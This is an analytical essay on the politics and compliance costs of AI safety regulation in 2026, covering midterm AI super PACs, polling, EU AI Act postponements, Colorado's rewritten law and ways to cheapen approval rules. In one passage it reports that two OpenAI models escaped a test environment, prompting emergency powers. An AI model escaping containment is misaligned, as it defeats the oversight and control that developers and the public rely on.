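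Sataua's race-by-race list shows more mixed results for safety groups than Hashim's claim that they "won big" that night. In Florida's 25th District, Public First's Republican arm spent $857,426 supporting Scott Singer, who lost to a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. It also backed Pete Ricketts, the Republican senator from Nebraska, who won. Most Republicans backed by either network lost, but Democrats did well almost everywhere, so many of these candidates might have lost without any AI money in the race.

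A super PAC's overall success rate is even less informative. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which the AI super PACs modeled themselves, advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Spreading small sums among likely winners earns goodwill and raises the success rate, but it changes few results.

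### Why popular rules may not decide elections

Large majorities of Americans favor AI regulation in principle. Issue One cites roughly 80 percent support for rules on AI safety and data security even if they slow development, which matches the result of a Gallup poll of about 3,100 adults in spring 2025. Only 9 percent of Gallup's respondents said the government should instead develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports a September 2026 CNN poll in which more than 75 percent had fears or concerns about the growth of AI.

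Few people base their vote on the issue, though. In October 2026 the New York Times and Siena asked voters to name, in their own words, the issue most important to their vote. Fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers, while 22 percent named the economy. A Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month asked for "the most important problem facing the US today", and 3 percent picked AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, point out that AI ranked above education in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and above crime in the Times/Siena poll of battleground states. But 0.5 percent of a 1,000-person poll is five people, so the exact rank of such a minor issue means little.

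A small group of voters can still decide a close race. Suppose 3 percent of voters care most about AI, and a third of them switch from one candidate to the other because of it. Each switch subtracts a vote from one side and adds one to the other, so the margin changes by 2 percentage points. That would not have changed the result for Graham, who lost by 4.4 points. Public First's leader, Brad Carson, has this effect in mind when he describes politics as "stitching together intense voters".

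Poll wording also matters, because support for a policy can fall sharply when a question mentions a cost that respondents would pay themselves. In January 2019 the health research organization KFF found that 56 percent of Americans favored a national health plan, but only 37 percent did when told that most people would pay more in taxes. Slower AI development is a mild drawback by comparison, since most people would hardly notice it. A poll that told people an AI law would raise prices or help Chinese competitors might find a drop similar to KFF's. Opponents would certainly mention those drawbacks in a campaign, so the 80 percent is probably closer to the most support a strict bill could get than to the support it would keep.

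Public anger about AI is also directed largely at data centers. Voters sided against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, and Democratic campaign messages attacked Republicans for supporting tax breaks for data center developers. People can see a data center, and they worry about their electricity bills. The yearly audit of a safety framework is much more remote to them. A legislator could therefore satisfy many angry voters by restricting construction without putting any new duty on frontier model developers.

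### What made strict rules more feasible in 2026

Developments in AI itself caused some of the most important changes. Anthropic's Mythos model gave the House sponsor of the Illinois audit bill an argument for outside checks, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers followed the escape of two OpenAI models from a test environment. The act's sponsors probably had part of the text ready before the escape, but an incident gives hesitant members a reason to support a power they would otherwise consider excessive.

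On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They endorsed no particular bill, and the letter could not have prompted the FRONTIER Act, which the House had sent to committees five days earlier. The letter may matter more in later debates, because when a company's lobbyist tells a committee that a limit on development is technically naive, members can now answer that people who build the models want the government to work on such a limit. The signatories chose to sign, so they may not represent their colleagues.

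Amodei outlined binding federal rules and other company leaders supported a slowdown, which also made it harder to dismiss strict rules as hostile to the industry. In November, the independent evaluator METR estimated that the pace of AI improvements at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own work (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*). That estimate gives legislators a concrete reason to consider regulating how companies use their own models internally, which most bills have treated lightly.

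Hashim predicts that in the first few months of 2027 Congress will pass a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. This would be a large step, since none of the three states with frontier AI laws requires approval. Irwin and colleagues expect Democrats to divide over AI, because they won with a wide range of candidates who agreed on little about it. President Trump would also have to sign the law, and Hashim can only guess that the size of the Republican defeat might persuade him.

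### When is "unworkable" true?

Companies that call a rule unworkable are usually the ones that would pay to comply with it, so they have a reason to exaggerate. They also risk little, because nobody can check a forecast about a bill that fails. Their objections often include no figures. For example, a legislative committee reprinted trade associations' complaints about SB 53, which gave none.

But a legislator who dismisses every industry complaint would sometimes dismiss a correct one, because companies know their own costs best. Only a developer knows how many people guard its model weights or how long its last round of tests took. Officials without that information can be badly wrong, as the Securities and Exchange Commission was when it greatly underestimated the cost of the Sarbanes-Oxley audits.

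A company's support for regulation may also be self-interested, which makes it less reliable as evidence. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," the former diplomat James Andrew Lewis told Earle.

Three checks help separate a real problem from a bargaining position.

A company that objects to a duty can give the committee its staff hours, outside fees and expected delays, in confidence if necessary. It should separate the costs the duty would add from the cost of work it already does. Legislators can also compare these figures with what the company tells investors, whom it is not allowed to mislead.

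If a company already obeys a comparable rule in another state or country, the rule is workable, but it may still be expensive. A developer might accept a very expensive rule in California because leaving would cost even more. Better evidence of the rule's cost would be whether the company delayed or withheld models there, or moved staff elsewhere.

Leading developers published safety frameworks and hired outside testers before any state required them to, so they cannot plausibly call either practice impossible. A legal duty can still cost more, because a company that tests voluntarily can cancel a test when it is short of time and choose a tester it likes.

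The checks give different answers for different complaints about the bills discussed earlier.

| Complaint | Most useful check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies need more than 15 days to report an incident | Similar laws | Weak for the largest developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill with its 72-hour deadline |
| Nobody is qualified to audit a frontier developer | Voluntary practice | Partly true: outside experts test models, but a yearly audit of legal compliance is new |
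| The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours was far too low | Cost data | Unresolved without companies' records of the hours they spend on comparable reports |
| A developer cannot predict which risks a court will find unreasonable | None of the three | Plausible, because neither SB 1047's release ban nor New York's took effect |

The last complaint is the hardest to test, and it concerns the kind of duty that failed most consistently in the states. Legislators could learn more by asking the company's lawyers and an outside expert to each apply the proposed standard to several models the company has already released. If they reach the same conclusions, the standard is probably clear enough to follow. If they disagree about most of the models, the company has a real objection, and the sponsors need to define the standard more precisely.

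## What happens when a costly AI law passes anyway?

Legislators can delay, narrow or repeal a law after they pass it, and officials can decline to enforce it. So a bill's expected benefit depends on its chance of taking effect as well as its chance of passing. In the invented example from earlier, a bill requiring reporting and audits had an expected benefit of 1.75, against 1.20 for reporting alone. If there were a 40 percent chance that legislators would repeal the audit law before it took effect, its expected benefit would fall to 1.05. The reporting-only bill would then be the better choice, as long as it was safe from repeal.

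Costly AI laws can be postponed or replaced before they take effect. The EU AI Act and a Colorado law both passed in 2024, and their heaviest duties concerned AI used for decisions such as whom to hire or lend to. By the end of July 2026, the EU had postponed those duties and Colorado had replaced its law, in both cases before the duties took effect. But the EU's duties for developers of the most capable models began on schedule.

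### How the EU AI Act passed

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Most of its duties concerned high-risk systems, which are either software for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and credit, or AI that performs a safety function in a product such as a lift or a medical device. Before selling such a system, companies must show that it meets requirements on matters such as training data and human oversight.

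The Commission expected most providers to be able to afford compliance. It originally estimated a maximum cost of about €10,000 for a company that already followed standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). Across all providers, the maximum was €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. Opponents instead cited the estimate of up to 17 percent of development costs.

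After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, legislators added duties for general-purpose models to the act. CSIS reports that national governments were reluctant from the outset, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The compromise gave developers of the most advanced models four broadly worded duties: evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep it secure. Experts would later write a voluntary code of practice on how to fulfill them. The European Parliament approved the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and it entered into force that August.

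The act was probably easier to pass because much of its cost was years away and not yet defined. The high-risk rules would not apply until August 2026 for sensitive uses and August 2027 for products, and standards bodies would settle most of the technical details after the vote. But the delay gave opponents at least two more years to campaign, and if the standards were late, companies would have to comply without them.

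### The Digital Omnibus

The standards were late. Standards save companies money because a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the act, and in some cases can assess its own system instead of paying an outside body. Many national governments also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the act.

EU leaders had also called in November 2024 for a "simplification revolution" to reduce the regulatory burden on business, and the Commission responded with ten packages of amendments on subjects from farming to defense. It published its changes to the AI Act in November 2025 as part of one package, the Digital Omnibus. The act might therefore have come under pressure even if its standards had been ready on time.

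The law that resulted, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), differs from the Commission's proposal as well as from the original act.

| | 2024 act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Rules apply from August 2026 | Once standards are ready, by December 2027 at the latest | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | August 2027 | Once standards are ready, by August 2028 at the latest | August 2, 2028 |
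| Staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Governments encourage it | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level |
| Registering systems exempt from the high-risk rules | Required | Not required | Required, with less information |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | February 2027 | December 2026 |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from December 2026 |

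Machinery makers gained the most among manufacturers, because separate rules for machinery will replace most of the act's direct requirements for their products. More small companies can use a simplified quality management system. The new definition of a safety component excludes features that only add convenience or efficiency, so fewer products count as high-risk.

Parliament approved the package on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It entered into force on July 27, six days before the rules for hiring and credit software would have applied, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

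The legislators' stated reason was that standards and national authorities were not ready on time, which had produced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". Part of the cost they cited came from the governments' own delays.

### How much the changes save

The Commission estimated that its proposal would save €297 million to €433 million a year, nearly all of it from two changes. Relieving companies of responsibility for AI literacy would save up to €223 million, and postponing the high-risk rules would save €68 million to €204 million.

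The first figure assumes that each of 222,750 companies using AI would spend an extra €1,000 on training because of the law. Legislators added the literacy duty during negotiations, so the original assessment did not cover it. The duty applied to every company that provided or used AI systems, even harmless ones. In a later survey, 54 percent of respondents said the duty had raised their costs because they didn't know what it required, although they were already training their staff. The final law keeps a softer version of the duty, so the saving is probably smaller than the Commission's largest item suggests.

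The second figure is based on a survey of companies that had pledged to follow parts of the act early. The Commission asked them how much the absence of standards would raise their costs, and calculated an average increase of 34 percent. For the original €200 million to €600 million, including verification, that is an increase of €68 million to €204 million.

| Expected increase in cost | Share of respondents |
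|---|---|
| More than 80 percent | 20 percent |
| 50 to 80 percent | 13 percent |
| 20 to 50 percent | 27 percent |
| No figure given | 40 percent |

The 34 percent average appears to count companies that gave no figure as expecting no increase. If they are left out and the other three groups are counted at 80, 65 and 35 percent, the average rises to about 57 percent and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. Both results are unreliable because they rest on few answers. The survey had 44 respondents, and the exact percentages for this question are possible only with 15 or 30 answers, so the 20 percent was three companies or six.

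The estimate also leaves out the value of the protection that people lose during the delay. The Commission acknowledged that the delay would postpone benefits for fundamental rights, but considered this proportionate because applying the rules without standards might be impractical or extremely expensive.

Some of the protection may never take effect. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. An employer could buy hiring software in 2029 that has never met the requirements, if its maker launched it in November 2027. The exemption also gives the maker a reason to avoid major improvements, because a significant design change would make the full requirements apply.

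Consumer groups had warned the Commission that delaying the rules would discourage companies from investing in compliance. A company that spent €100,000 preparing for August 2026 gained little over a competitor that had waited, and both now have some reason to expect another extension. The postponement also means nobody has measured what the high-risk rules cost in practice. The Commission conceded in 2025 that no reliable calculations existed, because most of the act did not yet apply.

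### The duties on general-purpose models went ahead

The Omnibus left the four duties on advanced models in place. They had applied since August 2025, and companies already had a detailed guide to them in the code of practice.

Independent experts wrote the code in consultation with companies and others, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025, more than two months after the planned date of May 2 (Jackson (2025), in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*). The fiercest dispute was over outside evaluations, which the AI Act treats as valuable but optional. Companies objected that requiring them went beyond the act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the group writing the chapter on reducing technical risks, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final code requires outside evaluations but, according to CSIS, exempts a company if its model is similar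 to another that is safe enough or if the company cannot find qualified evaluators. The second exemption could become important because few organizations can test a frontier model, and they may all be busy at the same time.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as "co-designed by AI stakeholders", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must prove by other means that it complies with the AI Act. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

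About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews (2025). The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, but not Meta or the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Meta's Joel Kaplan said that the code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025)). Elon Musk's xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but rejected those on transparency and copyright, so the safety duties can't have been its main objection.

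Developers then had a year in which the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate developers, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). According to Lawfare, it can also commission independent evaluations of a model, with access to source code. A developer that uses one of the code's exceptions could therefore still have to accept an outside evaluation.

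The Omnibus strengthened the Commission's AI Office, which regulates these companies. The office now supervises many products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot, instead of leaving them to authorities in 27 countries. The Commission estimated that these new tasks, as it had proposed them, would require 53 additional staff. But the Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a formal legal act, so the code will remain voluntary unless legislators change the law again.

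### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, resembled the EU's rules for high-risk AI. It covered AI used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, education and essential government services. Developers of these systems and companies that used them had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law also required risk-management programs, impact assessments and notices to consumers, and it let consumers correct errors and appeal decisions.

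When Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law in May 2024, he warned that it would create a complex compliance regime. He also asked legislators to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, then used a special session that summer to postpone the law to June 30, 2026.

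Before that date, xAI and the US Department of Justice challenged the law's constitutionality in federal court. The court suspended enforcement in April 2026 (Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists*, 2026). The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer while its replacement was pending (Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*). On May 14, Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

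Colorado's new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. It still requires disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. These penalties can still be serious for an ordinary business. If each missed notice counted as a separate violation, an employer that failed to notify 50 job applicants could owe $1 million, the same as California's maximum for one violation by a frontier developer.

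Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the rewrite as the result of years of negotiation between people who wanted more consumer protection and those who feared significant costs for companies. Many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado. But it is unclear whether the state ever estimated what private companies would pay. The fiscal note that Colorado's legislative staff publish on each bill covers the effect on public budgets.

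Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the change to scrutiny from the federal government as well as from the governor, so cost was not the only pressure. Legislators who feared losing in court had a reason to replace even a law that was cheap to comply with. The two years of delay mattered whether cost or federal scrutiny drove the change, because a federal administration hostile to state AI laws took office before Colorado's law applied.

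### Avoiding a costly law

A company can also escape a law that stays in force. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) call one way of doing this "avoision", which means obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. High compliance costs encourage companies to redesign a product or reorganize a business so that the expensive duties no longer apply. High penalties add to this incentive by making it risky to break the law openly. For the AI Act's most serious violations, they reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue.

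Yew and colleagues describe three ways a company can try to avoid or reduce its duties under the AI Act. It can try to stay outside the act, for example by adding a person who nominally makes the decision and then arguing that the software is not autonomous. It can claim an exemption, such as the one for scientific research. Or it can try to place its product in a category with lighter duties. The first method may leave people no safer, because a recruiter who sees an AI score for each applicant tends to rely on it too much. It might also fail in court, since the act covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy".

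European farming offers a precedent for avoiding the AI Act. After the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops that had similar qualities but fell outside the rules. When Yew and colleagues wrote in 2025, avoidance of the AI Act was still mostly a prediction, and they found little documentation of it. The postponement has since removed much of the immediate reason to avoid the high-risk rules.

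Some companies withhold products instead. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in about 180 countries in May 2023 but held it back from the EU until July while Ireland's privacy regulator sought more information. Apple kept Apple Intelligence off European iPhones until April 2025, citing EU competition rules for large platforms. In 2024 Meta withheld its image-processing Llama models from companies based in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. These decisions mainly concerned privacy or competition law, so they are evidence that developers will withhold AI products from Europe, but not that the AI Act has caused them to do so.

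Whether it makes sense for a company to leave a market depends on how much it earns there. Maintaining a quality management system could cost a small firm €71,400 a year, according to the 2021 study for the Commission. A firm that makes a €50,000 annual profit from European customers would lose money by staying. But if a tenth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU, that would be about $6.8 billion a year, hundreds of times the likely cost of following the code of practice. A developer of that size would be more likely to postpone a model than to leave.

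### Thousands of companies or a few

Costs that are small for each company can produce broad opposition. If 5,000 Colorado employers, lenders and hospitals each needed one impact assessment a year and paid $6,768 for it, the figure California's privacy regulator used for a risk assessment, they would pay about $34 million in total. That is less than the $50 million that reporting and audits might add to the costs of a single large frontier developer. But the 5,000 would include businesses in every legislator's district, many without a compliance department.

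The European numbers are similar. The Commission's assumptions imply that up to 7,425 companies provide high-risk systems. If that many companies shared the savings the Commission estimates from the delay, each would save roughly €9,000 to €27,000 a year. By contrast, the Commission expects the code's safety chapter to concern only a "small number of providers".

This seems to conflict with Olson's theory, which predicts that a few large companies will defend their interests better than thousands of small ones. Part of the explanation is that ordinary businesses already belonged to trade associations that lobby on many subjects, so they didn't have to organize from scratch. They also had more allies, since every EU government has manufacturers and employers to protect. Most frontier developers are American, and few EU countries besides France have a prominent one.

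A law is also harder to carry out when it covers more companies. Regulating thousands of different products requires common standards, qualified assessors and authorities in every country, and a delay in any of these raises costs for everyone. A few developers can discuss an unclear duty directly with one regulator, as the code's signatories do through a task force that the AI Office chairs.

But the general-purpose duties that survived were also mild. They cost little compared with the developers' revenue, and companies helped shape the code that explains them. A rule that made developers wait for permission might have ended up like the high-risk rules, even if only a few companies had opposed it. The costs of New York's RAISE Act fell on a few developers, yet legislators still agreed to weaken it before it took effect. The EU's enforcement powers are only a few months old, and developers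 may resist them more if the Commission orders a company to withdraw a popular model.

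## Can rules be made cheaper without making them weaker?

Some of the cost of complying with a safety rule adds no protection. A company loses as many sales in a month when its application sits unread at an agency as in a month when specialists test whether its model can help with a biological weapon, but only the testing can reveal a danger. A bill's sponsors can therefore make a rule cheaper without weakening it by cutting the waiting and keeping the testing. Most of the changes that legislators consider also give up some protection, though the lost protection is often worth less than the money saved.

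### Whom the law covers

The simplest way to cut costs is to exempt some companies. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) explains that a computing threshold once did this well, because training a model with 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023, and any company that could spend that much could afford to comply. But computing keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually takes in smaller companies. SB 1047 therefore added a minimum training cost of $100 million, but this would have exempted capable models that cost less to train. The bill would not have covered R1, a leading reasoning model of January 2025. Winter and Bullock point out that its developer, the Chinese startup DeepSeek, apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for R1's base model.

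Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal legislation in June that combines a computing threshold with a financial one. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test covers a company that builds powerful models before it has many customers. No test of this kind applies to a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply, so a government agency would review the criteria every year.

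Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047, later co-wrote *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which proposes regulating companies instead of individual models. Its sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The paper argues that training computation is becoming hard to count. For example, a developer may use one model to generate training data for another, and a law has to say whether that computing counts. Small models can also be very capable. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, but it could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding.

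This approach saves money mainly because nobody has to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust models they have already released, and under the EU AI Act it is often unclear whether a modified model is subject to separate requirements. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report on all its models at regular intervals and disclose any major decision likely to greatly increase capability or risk. In the high case of the earlier budget, eight model reports of 1,000 hours each cost $3.2 million a year. Two company-wide reports of 2,000 hours each would cost half as much.

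Protection might improve, because a company-wide duty can cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as a saboteur on the staff or the theft of a valuable training method. But Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach might be inadequate if many companies behind the frontier could build models that help make biological weapons, and they say they have no very good answer to this problem. They worry less that a developer would split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, since the law already has ways to treat related companies as one. The FRONTIER Act partly follows their approach by using AI spending to decide which developers have the heavier duties.

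A law could also apply only once a model shows a dangerous capability, such as guiding a beginner through making a pathogen. Such if-then rules exempt harmless models of any size and would partly address Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 regulated size instead of risk. Winter and Bullock favor them, and Anthropic's framework suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for danger. Suppose a thorough test costs $2 million and has a 20 percent chance of finding a dangerous capability, which would trigger a 60-day wait at $10 million a day. Running the test would cost the company $122 million on average, with $120 million of that coming from the possible wait. Legislators can reduce the incentive to avoid testing by requiring every covered company to run the tests, having outsiders repeat some of them,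 and making only the expensive duties depend on the results. This approach saves companies less money. It also leaves a gap during training, when capabilities are hardest to measure and some of the dangers may first appear.

### What companies write and file

Writing existing practice into law, as the states largely did, is cheap and stops companies from dropping the practice when competition gets tougher. But the law then has the same gaps as the practice.

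In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) finds such a gap in the federal blueprint OpenAI published in June 2026. A developer would write its own safety framework, report on it, and decide which passages to withhold as trade secrets or security risks. The yearly audit would check whether the developer followed the framework, but not whether its report was complete. Khan proposes that the developer file an unredacted copy with a regulator and that an official settle disputes over what it withheld. The developer already has that copy, so this change would strengthen the rule at very little cost.

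Several governments can also agree to accept the same filing. Suppose a company spends 1,000 hours on a report and another 800 rewriting it for each of three other jurisdictions, for a total of 3,400 hours. If those three accepted the original with a 50-hour supplement, the total would fall to 1,150. The public loses nothing from this if all four jurisdictions accept the most demanding version of the report, but settling on the weakest would greatly reduce protection. Bommasani and colleagues call harmonization critical to reducing developers' burdens, and OpenAI proposes in its blueprint that jurisdictions adopt common standards so that one audit can serve several of them. Khan warns that the industry can shape a single set of standards more easily. Writing common standards would also take time, because the state laws and the EU's code of practice use different definitions, thresholds and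 report formats.

Kierans and colleagues go further and claim that documentation can both improve safety and reduce developers' costs. They argue that good records help a careful company in court, and they draw comparisons with other industries. Aircraft software makers, for example, must document their work throughout a program's life, and the paper argues that the resulting certainty helped them innovate. But it concedes that such requirements can raise costs at first, and it contains no cost data from any AI developer. The paper also uses nuclear power as a comparison, but O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that quality-control and quality-assurance rules account for 23 percent of the cost of concrete in nuclear plants and 41 percent of the cost of steel.

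The earlier budget put the additional cost of reporting at no more than $20 million a year. If a catastrophe would cost a developer $10 billion in damages, disclosure would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of that payment by 0.2 percentage points. A reduction of that size is plausible for a careful company, but nobody has measured it. If disclosure reliably saved money, there would also be less need to force developers to disclose. Kierans and colleagues would make the saving more certain by capping the liability of companies that earn a safety certificate. The cap would lower developers' costs by shifting any damages above it to victims or taxpayers.

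### Who checks, and how long they may take

Phased deadlines give companies time to hire staff and governments time to write standards. Anthropic's framework would require independent evaluators within six months of enactment. OpenAI's blueprint would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models before release, but only once CAISI has the expertise and capacity. With a condition like that, the requirement may never take effect. Khan mentions a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks that still has no settled definition of a reportable incident. The risk is greater if the same bill overrides state laws immediately, because the public could lose the state rules years before the federal tests begin. Sponsors can avoid this gap without weakening protection by overriding state laws only from the day the federal duties start.

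The FRONTIER Act would use private licensed auditors, so the government wouldn't have to build a large staff. These auditors don't obviously save the developer money, since it pays their fees. Khan notes that governments usually license private assessors when there are too many cases for officials to handle. There are about five frontier developers, so government examiners might be faster to set up and more independent, if the agency could compete with industry salaries.

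A company that chooses its own evaluator may pick the most lenient one, a practice Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". In its framework, Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. Random assignment would add little to a developer's costs unless the developer had been relying on a lenient review.

Time limits matter more to companies than any of these choices. Before a major project can go ahead, federal agencies must study its environmental effects. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 government report in which the average study took 1,675 days, more than four and a half years, but cost only $250,000 to $2 million to prepare. A company waiting to start a project could easily lose more than that in a month.

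Under OpenAI's blueprint, a company could release its model without penalty if CAISI didn't finish evaluating it on time. Khan objects that this would make the rule weakest when the agency was most overloaded, and suggests a limited extension instead. Even if CAISI finished on time, it could only recommend changes, and the company would decide whether to release the model. Khan compares this to a government red team combined with a disclosure requirement.

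If a company has to wait for the result of such a test, it pays for the wait whether or not the government can block the release, so the criticism that the test is cheap because it binds so little is only partly right. At $10 million a day, a 30-day test costs $300 million. A test without the power to block spares the company the risk of refusal. A 5 percent chance that officials would keep the model off the market for another 180 days would cost it $90 million on average. In this example, the power to block adds less than a third to the cost of the test, but it is the only part that can stop a release the company is determined to make. If refusals were four times as likely, they would cost more than the wait, and developers would have a stronger case against that power.

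A test without a veto still has some force. The company would have to publish the findings and its response, and a jury might be harsh on a developer that had ignored an official warning. Officials who learned of a danger could also use other powers, such as export controls. But disclosure and lawsuits cannot undo a catastrophe, so a test without a veto is weakest against the risks these laws mainly address.

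### An approval bill with three changes

A hypothetical bill bars companies from releasing a model, or a new version of one, until a federal examiner approves it. Approval takes 90 days and each application costs $0.5 million. A large developer releases two major models and four minor versions a year. Each day of waiting costs it $10 million for a major model (between the low and high estimates given earlier) and $1 million for a minor version. A startup with $50 million in revenue releases one model a year and loses $50,000 for each day it waits.

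The sponsors then exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Next, they limit the approval requirement to models that are materially more capable in a dangerous area than those the company has already released. Finally, they let a company release a model after 30 days unless the examiner has refused it.

| Version of the bill | Large developer's yearly cost | Startup's yearly cost | Large developer's models examined | New gap in protection |
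|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $2,163m | $5m | 6 of 6 | None |
| With revenue threshold | $2,163m | $0 | 6 of 6 | Dangerous models from small companies |
| With capability trigger as well | $1,801m | $0 | 2 of 6 | Dangers in minor versions that the company's own tests missed |
| With 30-day limit as well | $601m | $0 | 2 of 6, if the examiner is on time | Models whose review is late |

The large developer's cost falls by 72 percent, and the examiner can still refuse a dangerous model. The capability trigger also makes the 30-day limit easier to meet. Suppose there are five large developers, and the agency has two teams that each need 25 days for a review, so together they can finish about 29 a year. The original bill would send them 30 from the large developers alone, and applications would pile up. The trigger cuts this to 10, so the teams could meet the limit most of the time. But if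 three companies applied in the same week, the third review would end around day 50, and that model could go on sale on day 30, before its review was finished. A short extension for such cases would prevent this.

Almost all of the remaining $601 million is the cost of waiting. Starting each review 20 days before the planned release would cut the total to $201 million, and the public would lose no protection as long as the company didn't change the model during the review.

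### Automated compliance

AI systems may soon do much of the compliance work. O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, expect AI to run safety tests, look for security flaws, draft reports, follow changes in the law and correspond with regulators. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, expects the cost of complying with most regulations to fall close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier think more of the cost will remain, because software agents cannot guard a building, for example. They add in a shorter Lawfare article that companies may still have to divert resources from more profitable uses.

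One proposal is an "automatability trigger", under which a rule takes effect only when AI has reduced the cost of complying with it below a set level. For example, Congress could pass an audit requirement now and have it start once the company's share of the work costs less than $1 million. This would help small companies most. But the rule wouldn't protect the public in the meantime, and nothing guarantees that cheap compliance tools will arrive before dangerous models do. Developers might also be slow to build tools that would bring the rule into force.

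Automating a company's compliance work does little to reduce the largest cost. In the high case of the earlier budget, staff time for documents, incident reports and evaluations costs about $37 million a year. If AI did 80 percent of that work, the company would save $30 million, or 19 percent of the total for reporting. Under a rule requiring permission before release, similar savings would be only about 1 percent of the high estimate, because most of that cost is delay. Automating the regulator's work, which O'Keefe and Frazier also recommend, could save more. If AI tools let the examiner in the invented bill finish in 10 days instead of 30, the large developer would save $400 million a year.

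Automated checks can also fail in ways that are hard to notice. Marino and Lane propose pairing a program that inspects an AI system for violations with another that repairs them. They consider a false finding of compliance the worse error, because the repair program then does nothing and the violation remains. The inspection program also needs accurate information about data and models that come from outside suppliers, and verifying it without direct access is an unsolved problem. Marino and Lane want the repaired system to be ready for use without human testing, because testing would slow the process down. For a frontier model, human testing might be worth the delay.

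### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock propose delaying heavy restrictions and using the time to prepare for them, a strategy they call "radical optionality". They assume that AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, but governments will need to oversee them because of their military uses, and building the capacity to do so takes years.

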